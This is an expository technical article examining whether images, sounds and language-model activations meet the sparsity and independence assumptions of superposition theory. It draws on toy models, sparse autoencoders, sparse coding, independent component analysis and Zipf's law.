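# Whether Natural Data Meets the Sparsity Assumptions of Superposition Theory

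## What superposition models assume about features

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed it to explain why single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. It now underlies much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. The theory assumes that only a few features in the data are active at once. In the models that made the theory well known, researchers used artificial data designed to meet this condition. Whether images, sounds and text also meet it is a separate empirical question.

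### Features, directions and interference

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in that space, such as a curve at some place in an image or the fact that a token (a word or piece of a word) refers to a certain person. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the theory its present form, considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper uses the third and acknowledges that it is slightly circular.

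The usual assumption is that each feature has a direction of its own. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ on some input, and its direction is the unit vector $w_i$, then the activations are a weighted sum:

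$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i$$

To read feature $i$, a later layer can project $h$ onto $w_i$. When all the directions are perpendicular, the projection returns exactly $x_i$. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular (the number grows exponentially with $m$), and superposition consists in using those. The cost shows up in the projection:

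$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The sum on the right is the interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls cross-talk. Every term contains some $x_j$, so a feature absent from the input adds nothing. Sparsity matters because overlapping directions cause interference only when their features are active.

Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are unavoidable if there are more features than neurons, but they can also occur when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, or through accidents of initialization. *Understanding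 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### The toy model and its data

Elhage and colleagues had no list of the true features of any real dataset, so they generated synthetic data. They gave it three properties that they believed real features have: features are rare, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. They supported the assumption of rarity by citing earlier work on the statistics of natural images and giving examples. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. These examples do not measure how rare features are in general, and others, such as brightness or the language of a text, would have made features seem less rare.

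In the synthetic data, each of $n$ features follows the same recipe, independently of the others:

$$x_i = 0 \ \text{ with probability } S, \qquad x_i \sim \text{Uniform}[0,1] \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The definition lets each feature have its own sparsity $S_i$, but the experiments mostly use one value $S$ for all features, so each fires with probability $p = 1 - S$. In a side note, Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and add that an exponential or power-law distribution "would also be very natural".

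The network squeezes the $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network represents depends on $S$, the probability that a feature is zero. When all features are always active ($S = 0$), the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At $S = 0.8$ it represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At $S = 0.9$ it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represents more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the data.

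Two features sharing one dimension are the simplest example of how superposition helps. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for features that are either on or off, with one placed at $+1$ and the other at $-1$. If only one is on, the sign of the activation identifies it and the ReLU readout is exact. If both are on, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. When each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and ignoring the other has an expected error of $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and much better when $p$ is small. A purely linear readout does not benefit from rarity here, because it explains at most half of each feature's variance at every $p$.

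The $p^2$ in this argument depends on the two features being independent as much as on their being rare. If they always fired together, the error from sharing would be $2p$, and sharing would be the worse option at any level of sparsity. If they never fired together, the error would be zero.

The paper's best-known results, the pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, come from what Elhage and colleagues call uniform superposition, in which all features are independent, equally important and equally frequent. They thought superposition in real networks was "almost certainly non-uniform" and tried a few small experiments with correlated features, but said they had no comprehensive theory of non-uniform superposition. Later work has trained toy models on data with other statistics. Later descriptions of the theory do not always include the original caution. *Not All Attention Is Equal*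 (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, states without qualification that superposition arises "because natural data distributions are sparse".

### How much interference a given sparsity produces

A rough calculation gives the condition some numbers. Suppose the feature directions are random. Two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have an overlap that averages zero, with variance $1/m$. It follows, as Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives, that the variance of the interference on a given input is the sum of the squared strengths of the other active features, divided by the number of dimensions. In the toy data each feature contributes $p\,E[x^2]$ to that sum on average, so

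$$\text{Var(interference)} \approx \frac{n\,p\,E[x^2]}{m}$$

with $E[x^2] = 1/3$ for the uniform distribution. Take 10,000 features in 500 dimensions. An active feature has a typical strength of 0.5.

| Firing probability $p$ | Features active per input | Standard deviation of interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.82 |

The signal is much larger than the interference at $p = 0.001$ but smaller at $p = 0.1$, where a single feature can't be read by projection. The two are equal at a $p$ of just under 0.04, when about 375 features are active.

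For features that are equally frequent and independent, training could not find directions much better than random ones. Shi and colleagues review a classical lower bound on the total squared overlap of $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, $n(n-m)/m$. For 10,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, this bound is only about 5% below the total for random directions. To reduce interference further, a trained network can give strongly overlapping directions to features that seldom occur together, which requires that the data contain such features, or it can filter the interference out afterwards.

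Filtering loses some real signals even in the favourable row of the table. Because the layer reads 10,000 features at once, some of the errors will be several standard deviations out. A threshold of about one third, four standard deviations up, removes nearly all the false signals, but it also removes every active feature weaker than one third. Under the uniform distribution, that is a third of the active features. If real features are weak most of the time and strong only occasionally, the same threshold removes more of them. The toy model's distribution, which was chosen arbitrarily, therefore directly affects how well superposition works.

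### Rare features and sparse inputs

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and one can hold without the other. A feature is sparse if it is rarely active across inputs, and an input is sparse if few features are active on it. Shi and colleagues write $p$ for the probability that a feature is active and $k$ for the number of features active together. Elhage and colleagues use the first meaning when they say that natural features "only rarely occur".

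The number of features, $n$, links how often each feature is active to how many are active at once, because the average number active is $np$. Interference depends on that product. If a million features each fire once in a thousand inputs, an average of 1,000 are active on each input, and in 500 dimensions the interference is 0.82, the same as in the bottom row of the table. If a thousand features each fire on 1% of inputs, each feature is ten times as common, but an average of only ten are active at once and the interference is 0.08. Showing that a particular feature is rare therefore does little to establish whether superposition is feasible unless the total number of features is also known, and nobody knows that number for real networks.

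The width a layer needs also depends on how many features are active at once. Vompa proves that, for any fixed set of $k$ active features out of $n$ with random directions, a width proportional to $k \log n$ is enough to read every feature to a given accuracy with high probability. Shi and colleagues discuss a result of Garg and colleagues showing that the required width grows nearly as $k^2$ if a single linear readout must work for every combination of $k$ features. In both results, the width depends on $n$ only through a logarithm.

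The gap between the two meanings also affects the original analysis. To explain why superposition helps, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features and observe that inputs with zero or one active feature dominate as $S$ approaches 1. This holds for 20 features that each fire 1% of the time, since 98% of inputs then have at most one active feature. With 10,000 features that each fire 0.1% of the time, only about one input in two thousand has at most one. The problem was milder in their trained models because each feature overlapped with only a few others, but rarity alone is not enough to extend the argument from single active features to large $n$.

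Superposition does not imply sparsity in a third possible sense, that most of the activations themselves are zero. As Barez and colleagues note, it requires only that few features be active, and the hidden state that carries them can be dense.

### The assumptions to test

Put together, the toy data embodies six assumptions that one can compare with natural data.

- Features are rare. Each one is zero on most inputs, and exactly zero, not merely small.
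- All features are about equally frequent. If they are not, the term $np$ in the interference formula becomes a sum of individual frequencies, and a few common features can dominate it. One that is always on adds as much as a thousand that fire once in a thousand inputs, although a bias can subtract whatever part of its value is constant.
- Strengths are simple. An active feature has a single number attached to it, drawn from a bounded distribution with no extreme values, and that number scales a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that common methods for recovering concepts take the single direction for granted as well.
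- Features are independent of one another. With random directions, correlations leave the average interference unchanged, but they make the number of active features swing more widely from input to input, and they decide which pairs can safely share a dimension.
- Successive inputs are independent. The toy model draws every input afresh, whereas tokens come in order. If the same features stay on through a passage, the same interference recurs at each token, and a later layer cannot remove it by averaging over the passage.
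- One sparsity level describes everything. With a single $S$ and independent features, the number active hardly varies: when the average is 10, the standard deviation is about 3.

The theory depends on some of these assumptions more than others. Superposition requires the number of active features to be small enough for the available width. It can still occur when features are correlated or differ in frequency, though the geometry may change. The regular polygons require nearly all of the assumptions.

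### Sparse autoencoders

Testing these assumptions on a language model requires some way of finding its features, and the usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

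Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ a function that sets many entries to zero. The entries of $f$ are the latents, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. A latent need not match a feature of the model. There are normally many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

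They used a ReLU for $\sigma$ and trained with the loss

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents. It stands in for a penalty on the number of nonzero latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. But the L1 penalty also shrinks latents that should be large.

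Later variants try to avoid this. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compares the main ones. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, $k$ per input on average, so some inputs can use more than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets everything below it to zero. It penalizes the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient because the count has no usable gradient.

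Two measurements are common in work with SAEs. The density of a latent, or its firing frequency, is the fraction of tokens on which it is active (greater than zero). L0 is the number of latents active on one token, usually given as an average. Density corresponds to how rare a feature is, and L0 to how sparse an input is. The densities of all the latents add up to the average L0.

### Measuring sparsity with a sparse tool

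Bussmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. With 12,288 latents and an average of 32 active, the mean density is 32 divided by 12,288, or 0.26%. With 24,576 latents and the same 32 active, it is 0.13%. Neither figure depends on GPT-2, because the researchers chose the number of latents and the average number active before training. Any other network would have given the same mean.

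Penalties let the data affect L0 slightly more, since L0 then depends on how easily the activations compress, but the experimenter still controls it by setting the penalty. To compare JumpReLU SAEs with the other kinds at about 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues set the penalty to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008. The activations all came from the same layer of the same model.

Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to look for a sparse decomposition because they believed, from work on natural images and a handful of known features, that the underlying variables were sparse. That belief was a sensible reason to choose the method, but the sparsity of the output cannot then serve as evidence for it. Studies that use SAEs to measure superposition inherit the same condition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) states explicitly that SAEs should recover the underlying features "if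 networks truly employ superposition".

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE architecture makes assumptions about how concepts are laid out, and that these determine which concepts it can detect. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions, because they use the same number of latents for every input. In tests on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. *Priors in Time* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating training objectives as priors. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the implied prior is that inputs are independent of each other and that, given how many latents are active, any set of that size is equally likely. The toy model's data comes close to fitting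 this prior. Enough data can override a prior, but where the evidence is weak, an SAE's results will lean towards the superposition assumptions being tested.

Finding interpretable latents also doesn't show that superposition theory's assumptions about features hold. Barez and colleagues observe that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

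SAE measurements are still informative about properties that training did not constrain. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of active latents per token, and Bussmann and colleagues found that the number ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Much of the low end came from the marker that opens each text, where there is little to represent. This spread is evidence against a fixed sparsity level because the method did not require it. Differences in density between latents of one SAE, and latents that stay active over many consecutive tokens, are informative for the same reason. A low average density is weak evidence that features are rare, since the method would produce it anyway. One direct check is to train SAEs on networks with random weights and see whether the sparsity remains. If an SAE's loss penalized each firing, a latent that still fires on half of all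 tokens is harder to attribute to the penalty.

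## Sparse and independent components in natural images and sounds

The idea that natural data is sparse predates superposition theory and comes from research on vision. Neuroscientists wanted to know why cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond to edges at particular places and angles. David Field argued in 1987 and again in 1994 that a good visual code activates each of its detectors as rarely as possible, and that natural images allow such a code. Early tests of this could apply a chosen filter to many images and look at the distribution of its outputs, without needing a learned dictionary.

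### Heavy tails and kurtosis

A linear filter multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weights are positive on one side of a line, negative on the other, and sum to zero, the output is zero when the patch is uniform, but it is large when an edge runs along the line. Photographs contain large smooth areas and comparatively few edges, so most outputs are near zero and a few are very large.

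*Random Cascades on Wavelet Trees* (Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky, 2001) compares filter outputs for a photograph and for Gaussian noise. The filters are wavelets, which repeat one basic shape at many positions and sizes. On a logarithmic scale, the histogram for noise is an upside-down parabola, as expected for a Gaussian. The photograph's histogram has much heavier tails, as do the histograms for a wide range of filters and natural images.

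The usual summary of this shape is kurtosis. For a filter output $u$ with mean $\bar u$,

$$K = \frac{E[(u-\bar u)^4]}{\left(E[(u-\bar u)^2]\right)^2} - 3$$

The fourth power in kurtosis gives extreme values a lot of weight. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0, and a double-exponential distribution, which falls off in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, has a kurtosis of 3. Distributions with positive kurtosis are called "super-Gaussian".

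Kurtosis also gives a rough way to compare the toy model's features with real images. If a feature is active with probability $p$, and its value is equally likely to be positive or negative (as a filter output is), then $E[x^2] = p/3$ and $E[x^4] = p/5$, so $K = 1.8/p - 3$. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 177, and one that is active on 10% has 15.

### Learning a sparse code

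Choosing filters by hand leaves open whether other filters would give sparser outputs. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), let an algorithm find them. They assumed that an image patch $I$ is a sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, which are small patterns of light and dark, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that changes from patch to patch. This is the same equation that superposition theory uses for activations, with pixels in place of neurons. The algorithm minimizes

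$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity that is lower for one large coefficient than for several moderate ones. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of $S(x)$: $-e^{-x^2}$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$. The last is the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues later used in their SAEs. These SAEs descend from sparse coding but compute their latents in a single step, whereas sparse coding solves a small optimization problem for every patch.

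The penalty can also be read as a prior, the distribution expected of the coefficients before seeing an image. Minimizing $E$ amounts to finding the most probable coefficients if each has a prior probability proportional to $e^{-S}$. For $S = \log(1+x^2)$, $e^{-S}$ is $1/(1+x^2)$, which gives the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Because the penalty is a sum over coefficients, the prior is a product over them and so treats them as independent. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the length of each basis function during training so that all coefficients had equal variance. Their method therefore assumed sparse, independent coefficients of equal variance, properties that the toy model later built into its data.

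The training images were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field filtered them to even out the power across spatial frequencies, cut them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and trained 192 basis functions on about 400,000 patches. The functions began as random patterns, and nearly all ended up as short oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and one range of scales, much like the patterns V1 cells respond to. All three penalties gave qualitatively similar results.

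Kurtosis rose from 7.0 with random patterns before training to 20 after it, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Olshausen and Field point out that the initial value is partly due to the penalty, which pushes small coefficients towards zero whatever the basis functions are. The increase is better evidence about images, since the penalty was equally strong in both cases. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images made of sparse pixels, gratings or stripes, and it recovered the components correctly. These datasets were all sparse by construction, so the tests don't show what the algorithm would return for data that isn't sparse.

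Principal component analysis (PCA) provides one comparison between natural images and less structured data. PCA finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible, using only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its components look the same for natural images as for noise with the same power at each spatial frequency but randomized phases, even though such noise has no edges. Pairwise correlations therefore don't capture what makes natural images sparse.

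The coefficients in this model are also not quite sparse in the toy model's sense, because most are small rather than exactly zero. The penalty $\log(1+x^2)$ is flat at zero, so it barely pushes small coefficients any closer to zero. The number of "active" coefficients in a patch therefore depends on the chosen threshold. With the penalty $|x|$, many coefficients would be exactly zero, but those zeros would result from the choice of penalty.

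*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies the case closest to superposition, where there are more basis functions than effective dimensions in the input. The functions then overlap, and many combinations of them can produce the same patch. The sparseness penalty selects among them by favouring the few functions that describe the patch best. This makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the image, even though the image is a linear function of the coefficients.

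### Independent components

*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) started from independence instead of sparsity. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each image patch $x$ is a mixture $x = As$ of statistically independent causes $s$, and looks for a matrix of filters $W$ whose outputs $u = Wx$ recover them.

The two goals are related through entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. For two outputs,

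$$H(u_1, u_2) = H(u_1) + H(u_2) - I(u_1, u_2)$$

where $I$ is the information that each carries about the other. If the joint entropy on the left stays fixed, lowering the individual entropies must also lower the shared information. Outputs with a sharp peak at zero have low entropy for their variance, so a search for sparse outputs will tend to find independent ones, and the reverse.

Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They first whitened the patches, removing all pairwise correlations and giving every direction the same variance. Their algorithm then passed each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusted the filters to maximize the joint entropy of the results. It produced 144 filters, most of them small oriented edge detectors. The average kurtosis of their outputs was 10.04, compared with 3.74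 for PCA filters and 4.5 for filters that only whiten the image locally.

By the formula above, a toy feature that fired on about 14% of inputs would have a kurtosis of 10, and one that fired on about 8% would have a kurtosis of 20, as in Olshausen and Field's code. Both rates are much higher than the 0.1% or 1% at which superposition works best. But the conversion assumes that a feature is either off or drawn from a uniform distribution, and the measured histograms don't separate cleanly into off and on.

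The S-shaped function also introduces a prior, because the algorithm performs ICA reliably only when the independent components are super-Gaussian. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge this, but report that ICA algorithms without the assumption still find mostly super-Gaussian components in images, along with a few sub-Gaussian ones. This is fairly good evidence that the heavy tails come from the images rather than the algorithm. One of their own filters measured a patch's average brightness, which is an obvious property of an image but not a rare one, and its output was more Gaussian than those of the other filters.

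ICA in this form cannot say anything about superposition itself, since it finds exactly as many components as there are pixels.

The same approach works on sound, with short stretches of waveform as input. *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) reports that filters optimized for independence on natural sounds respond to a limited band of frequencies for a limited time, much like auditory nerve fibres.

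### The dependence that remains

ICA looks for the most independent outputs that a linear filter can give, which need not be independent. Schwartz and Simoncelli tested this by taking pairs of filters and plotting the distribution of one output, $L_2$, for each value of the other, $L_1$. In natural images the average of $L_2$ was zero whatever the value of $L_1$, so the two were uncorrelated. But the spread of $L_2$ grew with the size of $L_1$, whether $L_1$ was positive or negative. They describe the relationship as

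$$\text{Var}(L_2 \mid L_1) = w L_1^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $w$ is larger for some pairs of filters than for others, and zero for an independent pair. When one filter responds strongly, the other is likely to respond strongly too, with either sign.

They found the same pattern in natural sounds, including speech, using filters tuned to frequencies such as 2,000 and 2,840 Hz. It persisted for filters that did not overlap and for filters optimized for independence. White noise passed through the same filters showed almost no dependence, so the filters were not the source of the dependence in natural sounds.

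Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, explain why large filter responses tend to occur near one another. An edge or corner produces responses at several scales and orientations around one location. The sign and relative size of each response depend on the edge's exact position and orientation, but all of them grow with its contrast. A large response in one filter therefore suggests high contrast, which makes large responses nearby more likely. Wainwright and colleagues add that independence was never very plausible for a linear model. Even if the objects in a scene were independent, nearer objects would hide those behind them, so their contributions to the image would not simply add together.

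Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, found that one simple model accounts for both the heavy tails and the linked variances. In a Gaussian scale mixture, a group of neighbouring outputs is

$$c = \sqrt{z}\,u$$

where $u$ is an ordinary Gaussian vector and $z$ is a positive random number, shared by the whole group, that acts like local contrast. For a fixed $z$ the outputs are Gaussian. Heavy tails appear only when outputs from places with different $z$ go into one histogram. A short calculation gives the kurtosis of each output as

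$$K = \frac{3\,\text{Var}(z)}{E[z]^2}$$

so a kurtosis of 10 requires only that the variance of $z$ be about 3.3 times its squared mean.

A Gaussian scale mixture can produce heavy-tailed filter responses without any feature being rare. Every component is present in every patch, and the heavy tails come entirely from variation in a shared multiplier. A heavy-tailed histogram from a single filter therefore fits this model as well as it fits a feature that is usually absent, and telling the two apart requires looking at several filters together.

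The difference would also affect interference, which depends on the sum of the other components' squared strengths. For 100 components with a kurtosis of 10, the standard deviation of this sum across inputs is about 35% of its mean if the components are independent and about 185% if they share a multiplier. With a shared multiplier, some inputs would therefore have far more interference than average and many would have very little. But the signal grows with the same multiplier, so the ratio of signal to interference need not get worse. A fixed threshold would still fail, because it would let interference through at high contrast and remove real signals at low contrast.

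Schwartz and Simoncelli's remedy is to divide each squared output by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared outputs plus a constant:

$$R_j = \frac{L_j^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \sum_k w_{jk} L_k^2}$$

They set the weights from the statistics of natural images or sounds. The resulting outputs were significantly more independent than the original ones and reproduced several known behaviours of neurons in V1 and the auditory nerve. Further linear filtering could not have made the original outputs more independent, because they were already uncorrelated and the remaining dependence was in their variances.

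### How little the oriented filters remove

The dependence that ICA removes can be measured in bits, usually with multi-information, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual outputs minus their joint entropy. Multi-information is zero only if all the outputs are independent. It is very hard to estimate in many dimensions, but the difference in multi-information between two linear codes is much easier to estimate because the joint entropy cancels.

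Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, compared ICA with several methods that remove only pairwise correlations, using image patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. The methods' filters looked very different, but their reductions in multi-information were all within about 5% of one another. The extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, repeated the comparison more thoroughly. As a baseline, they whitened the patches and rotated them at random, which gives filters with no recognizable shape. The baseline removed 4.07 bits per component from colour images and 3.13 bits from greyscale ones. ICA removed a further 0.13 bits from colour images and 0.08 bits from greyscale ones, or 3.20% and 2.39% of ICA's total reduction. Larger patches did not change the result.

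They also measured how well each method works as a probability model of image patches. The table gives the average code length in bits per component, where lower is better.

| Model of the patches | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening filters | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| PCA | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| ICA | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Spherically symmetric | 1.67 | 1.65 |

The last model describes only how far a whitened patch is likely to lie from the average patch, and treats all directions as equivalent. It has two parameters, while the rotation in ICA takes about 10,000 for the colour patches. Superposition theory and ICA both assume that some directions are special because they correspond to features. For small image patches, a model with no special directions but a realistic distribution of overall contrast does better than one with carefully chosen directions and independent strengths. The directions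 do carry some information, since ICA improves on random filters, but modelling the shared contrast correctly helps more. Sinz and Bethge (2008) likewise found that adjusting for contrast can remove a significant amount of redundancy.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested the independence of the ICA outputs directly. They shuffled each output separately across patches, which preserves its histogram but removes any dependence on the other outputs, and then computed the random filters' responses to the shuffled data. If the outputs had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution of these responses. But the responses had a double-exponential distribution for the real data and a nearly Gaussian one for the shuffled data.

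The same conclusion follows from Bell and Sejnowski's numbers. A random mixture of 144 independent components, each with a kurtosis of 10, would have a kurtosis of about 0.2, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian. The outputs of PCA and whitening filters are also mixtures of the ICA outputs, though not random ones, and their kurtosis was around 4. Most of the heavy-tailedness under arbitrary filters is probably due to the components being large in the same samples.

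Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated a much larger advantage for ICA, more than 100% for colour images and about 20% for greyscale ones. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the result on the same colour images, and could not identify the cause of the discrepancy because the original estimation procedure was unclear. They published their own code. Their figures cover only the dependence that linear filters can remove. Among the attempts to estimate the total that they review, one put the dependence beyond pairwise correlations at a fifth of the pairwise amount, and another put it above the pairwise amount. Structure that accounts for few bits can still matter, since changing it can alter what a viewer recognizes in a texture.

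### Choosing how sparse and how overcomplete a code should be

In all of this work, the researchers chose the number of components, and the penalty or prior largely determined how sparse they were. In *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (2007), Berkes, Turner and Sahani tried to estimate both from the images. Researchers would later ask how many components language models have and how sparse those components are.

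They kept the linear model and gave each coefficient a Student-t prior,

$$p(x) \propto \left(1 + \frac{x^2}{\alpha\lambda^2}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$$

in which $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\alpha$ the sparsity. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the Cauchy distribution, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches a Gaussian. To compare settings, they used the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all possible values of the model's parameters. Adding components that the data doesn't need lowers this average, so a larger model does not win automatically.

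Computing the marginal likelihood for every combination of sparsity and size takes too much computation. Instead, for each value of $\alpha$, Berkes and colleagues started with more components than they expected to need and used a fast approximate method to prune the superfluous ones. They then compared the resulting models with a slower sampling method, because the fast one is biased towards distributions that are closer to Gaussian.

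In tests on artificial data with a known number of components, the pruning recovered the right number when there were between half and twice as many components as dimensions. It somewhat underestimated the number when there were between 2.5 and 3 times as many, but these estimates were still far higher than any it gave for real images.

For the real data, Berkes and colleagues took patches of 9 by 9 pixels from 36 photographs, whitened them and reduced them to 36 dimensions. The best model had $\alpha = 2.09$, which is extremely sparse. But the number of components was only 1 to 1.3 times the number of dimensions, or at most about 47. Sparser models had slightly more components, as one would expect if specialized components are needed less often. Berkes and colleagues suggest that highly overcomplete models with this prior may be overfitting. For comparison, *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete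 model for natural images by model selection* (Turner, Berkes and Sahani, 2008) puts the overcompleteness of V1 at 100 to 300 times.

Superposition theory assumes that data is sparse and that describing it takes many more elements than it has dimensions. This result supports the first assumption but gives no sign that the second is true of images. The second finding can't be assumed to hold for neural networks, because the elements here are pixel patterns that add up to a tiny patch. A network's features include things like dog heads, which no sum of fixed pixel patterns can describe, and there could be far more of them.

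The estimate of sparsity also depends on the prior. The marginal likelihood kept rising as $\alpha$ fell, up to the sparsest model in the comparison, so the study did not find an optimal level of sparsity. Berkes and colleagues doubted that the Student-t was the best choice, because at low $\alpha$ it produces occasional values so extreme that real data may never contain them. Its kurtosis is undefined for any $\alpha$ below 4. Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky had already rejected tails of this type for image wavelets because the measured tails fall off faster.

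Shared changes in contrast may also account for some of the extreme sparsity that the method found. The Student-t is itself a Gaussian scale mixture, but in Berkes and colleagues' model each coefficient has its own independent multiplier, whereas in Wainwright and Simoncelli's model neighbours can share one. When the contrast of a whole patch rises, many coefficients become large at once, which is improbable under the independent model. Fitting that model to such patches can therefore favour heavier tails for every coefficient, which means a lower $\alpha$.

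## How often features fire in language models

In the basic toy model, every feature has the same chance of firing. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because words differ enormously in frequency. A model that represents many words, names and topics as separate features will presumably have some features that fire thousands of times as often as others.

### Zipf's law

Rank the words in a large collection of text from most to least common. Under Zipf's law, which bears the name of the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, a word's frequency $f$ depends on its rank $r$ as

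$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{a}}, \qquad a \approx 1$$

so the hundredth word is about a hundredth as common as the first. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie near a straight line with a slope of $-1$.

The fit is worst at the two ends. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, note that the few most common words often occur more often than predicted, and that rare words depart from the smooth curve partly because many occur only once in a dataset. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites measurements on many languages in which the line bends. The reported exponents correspond to an $a$ of about 1 for words more common than roughly one in 10,000, and about 1.4 for rarer words.

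Language models read tokens, which need not be words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a token vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton found that token frequencies move closer to Zipf's law as the number of merges grows. A feature that detected one token would therefore have a frequency on a Zipf-like curve. But a feature for French text or for being inside a quotation fires on thousands of different tokens, and Zipf's law does not determine how common such features are. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for SAEs, uses Zipfian firing rates by default, by analogy with the frequencies of concepts in natural data. Measurements are needed to establish whether a real model's features follow such a curve.

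### Making and reading a density histogram

To make a density histogram, researchers run a model on a large sample of text, pass the activations through an SAE, and measure the density of each latent. Densities span several powers of ten, so they take logarithms before sorting the latents into bins. The height of each bar is the number of latents in that bin.

A histogram of latent densities counts each latent once, however often it fires. A latent with a density of 1% adds as much to L0 as a thousand latents with a density of 0.001%, so the latents in a tall bar at the low-density end may make up very few of those active on a typical token. Rare latents can also look dead if the sample is too small. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ fires about once in ten million tokens, so it probably won't fire in a sample of one million.

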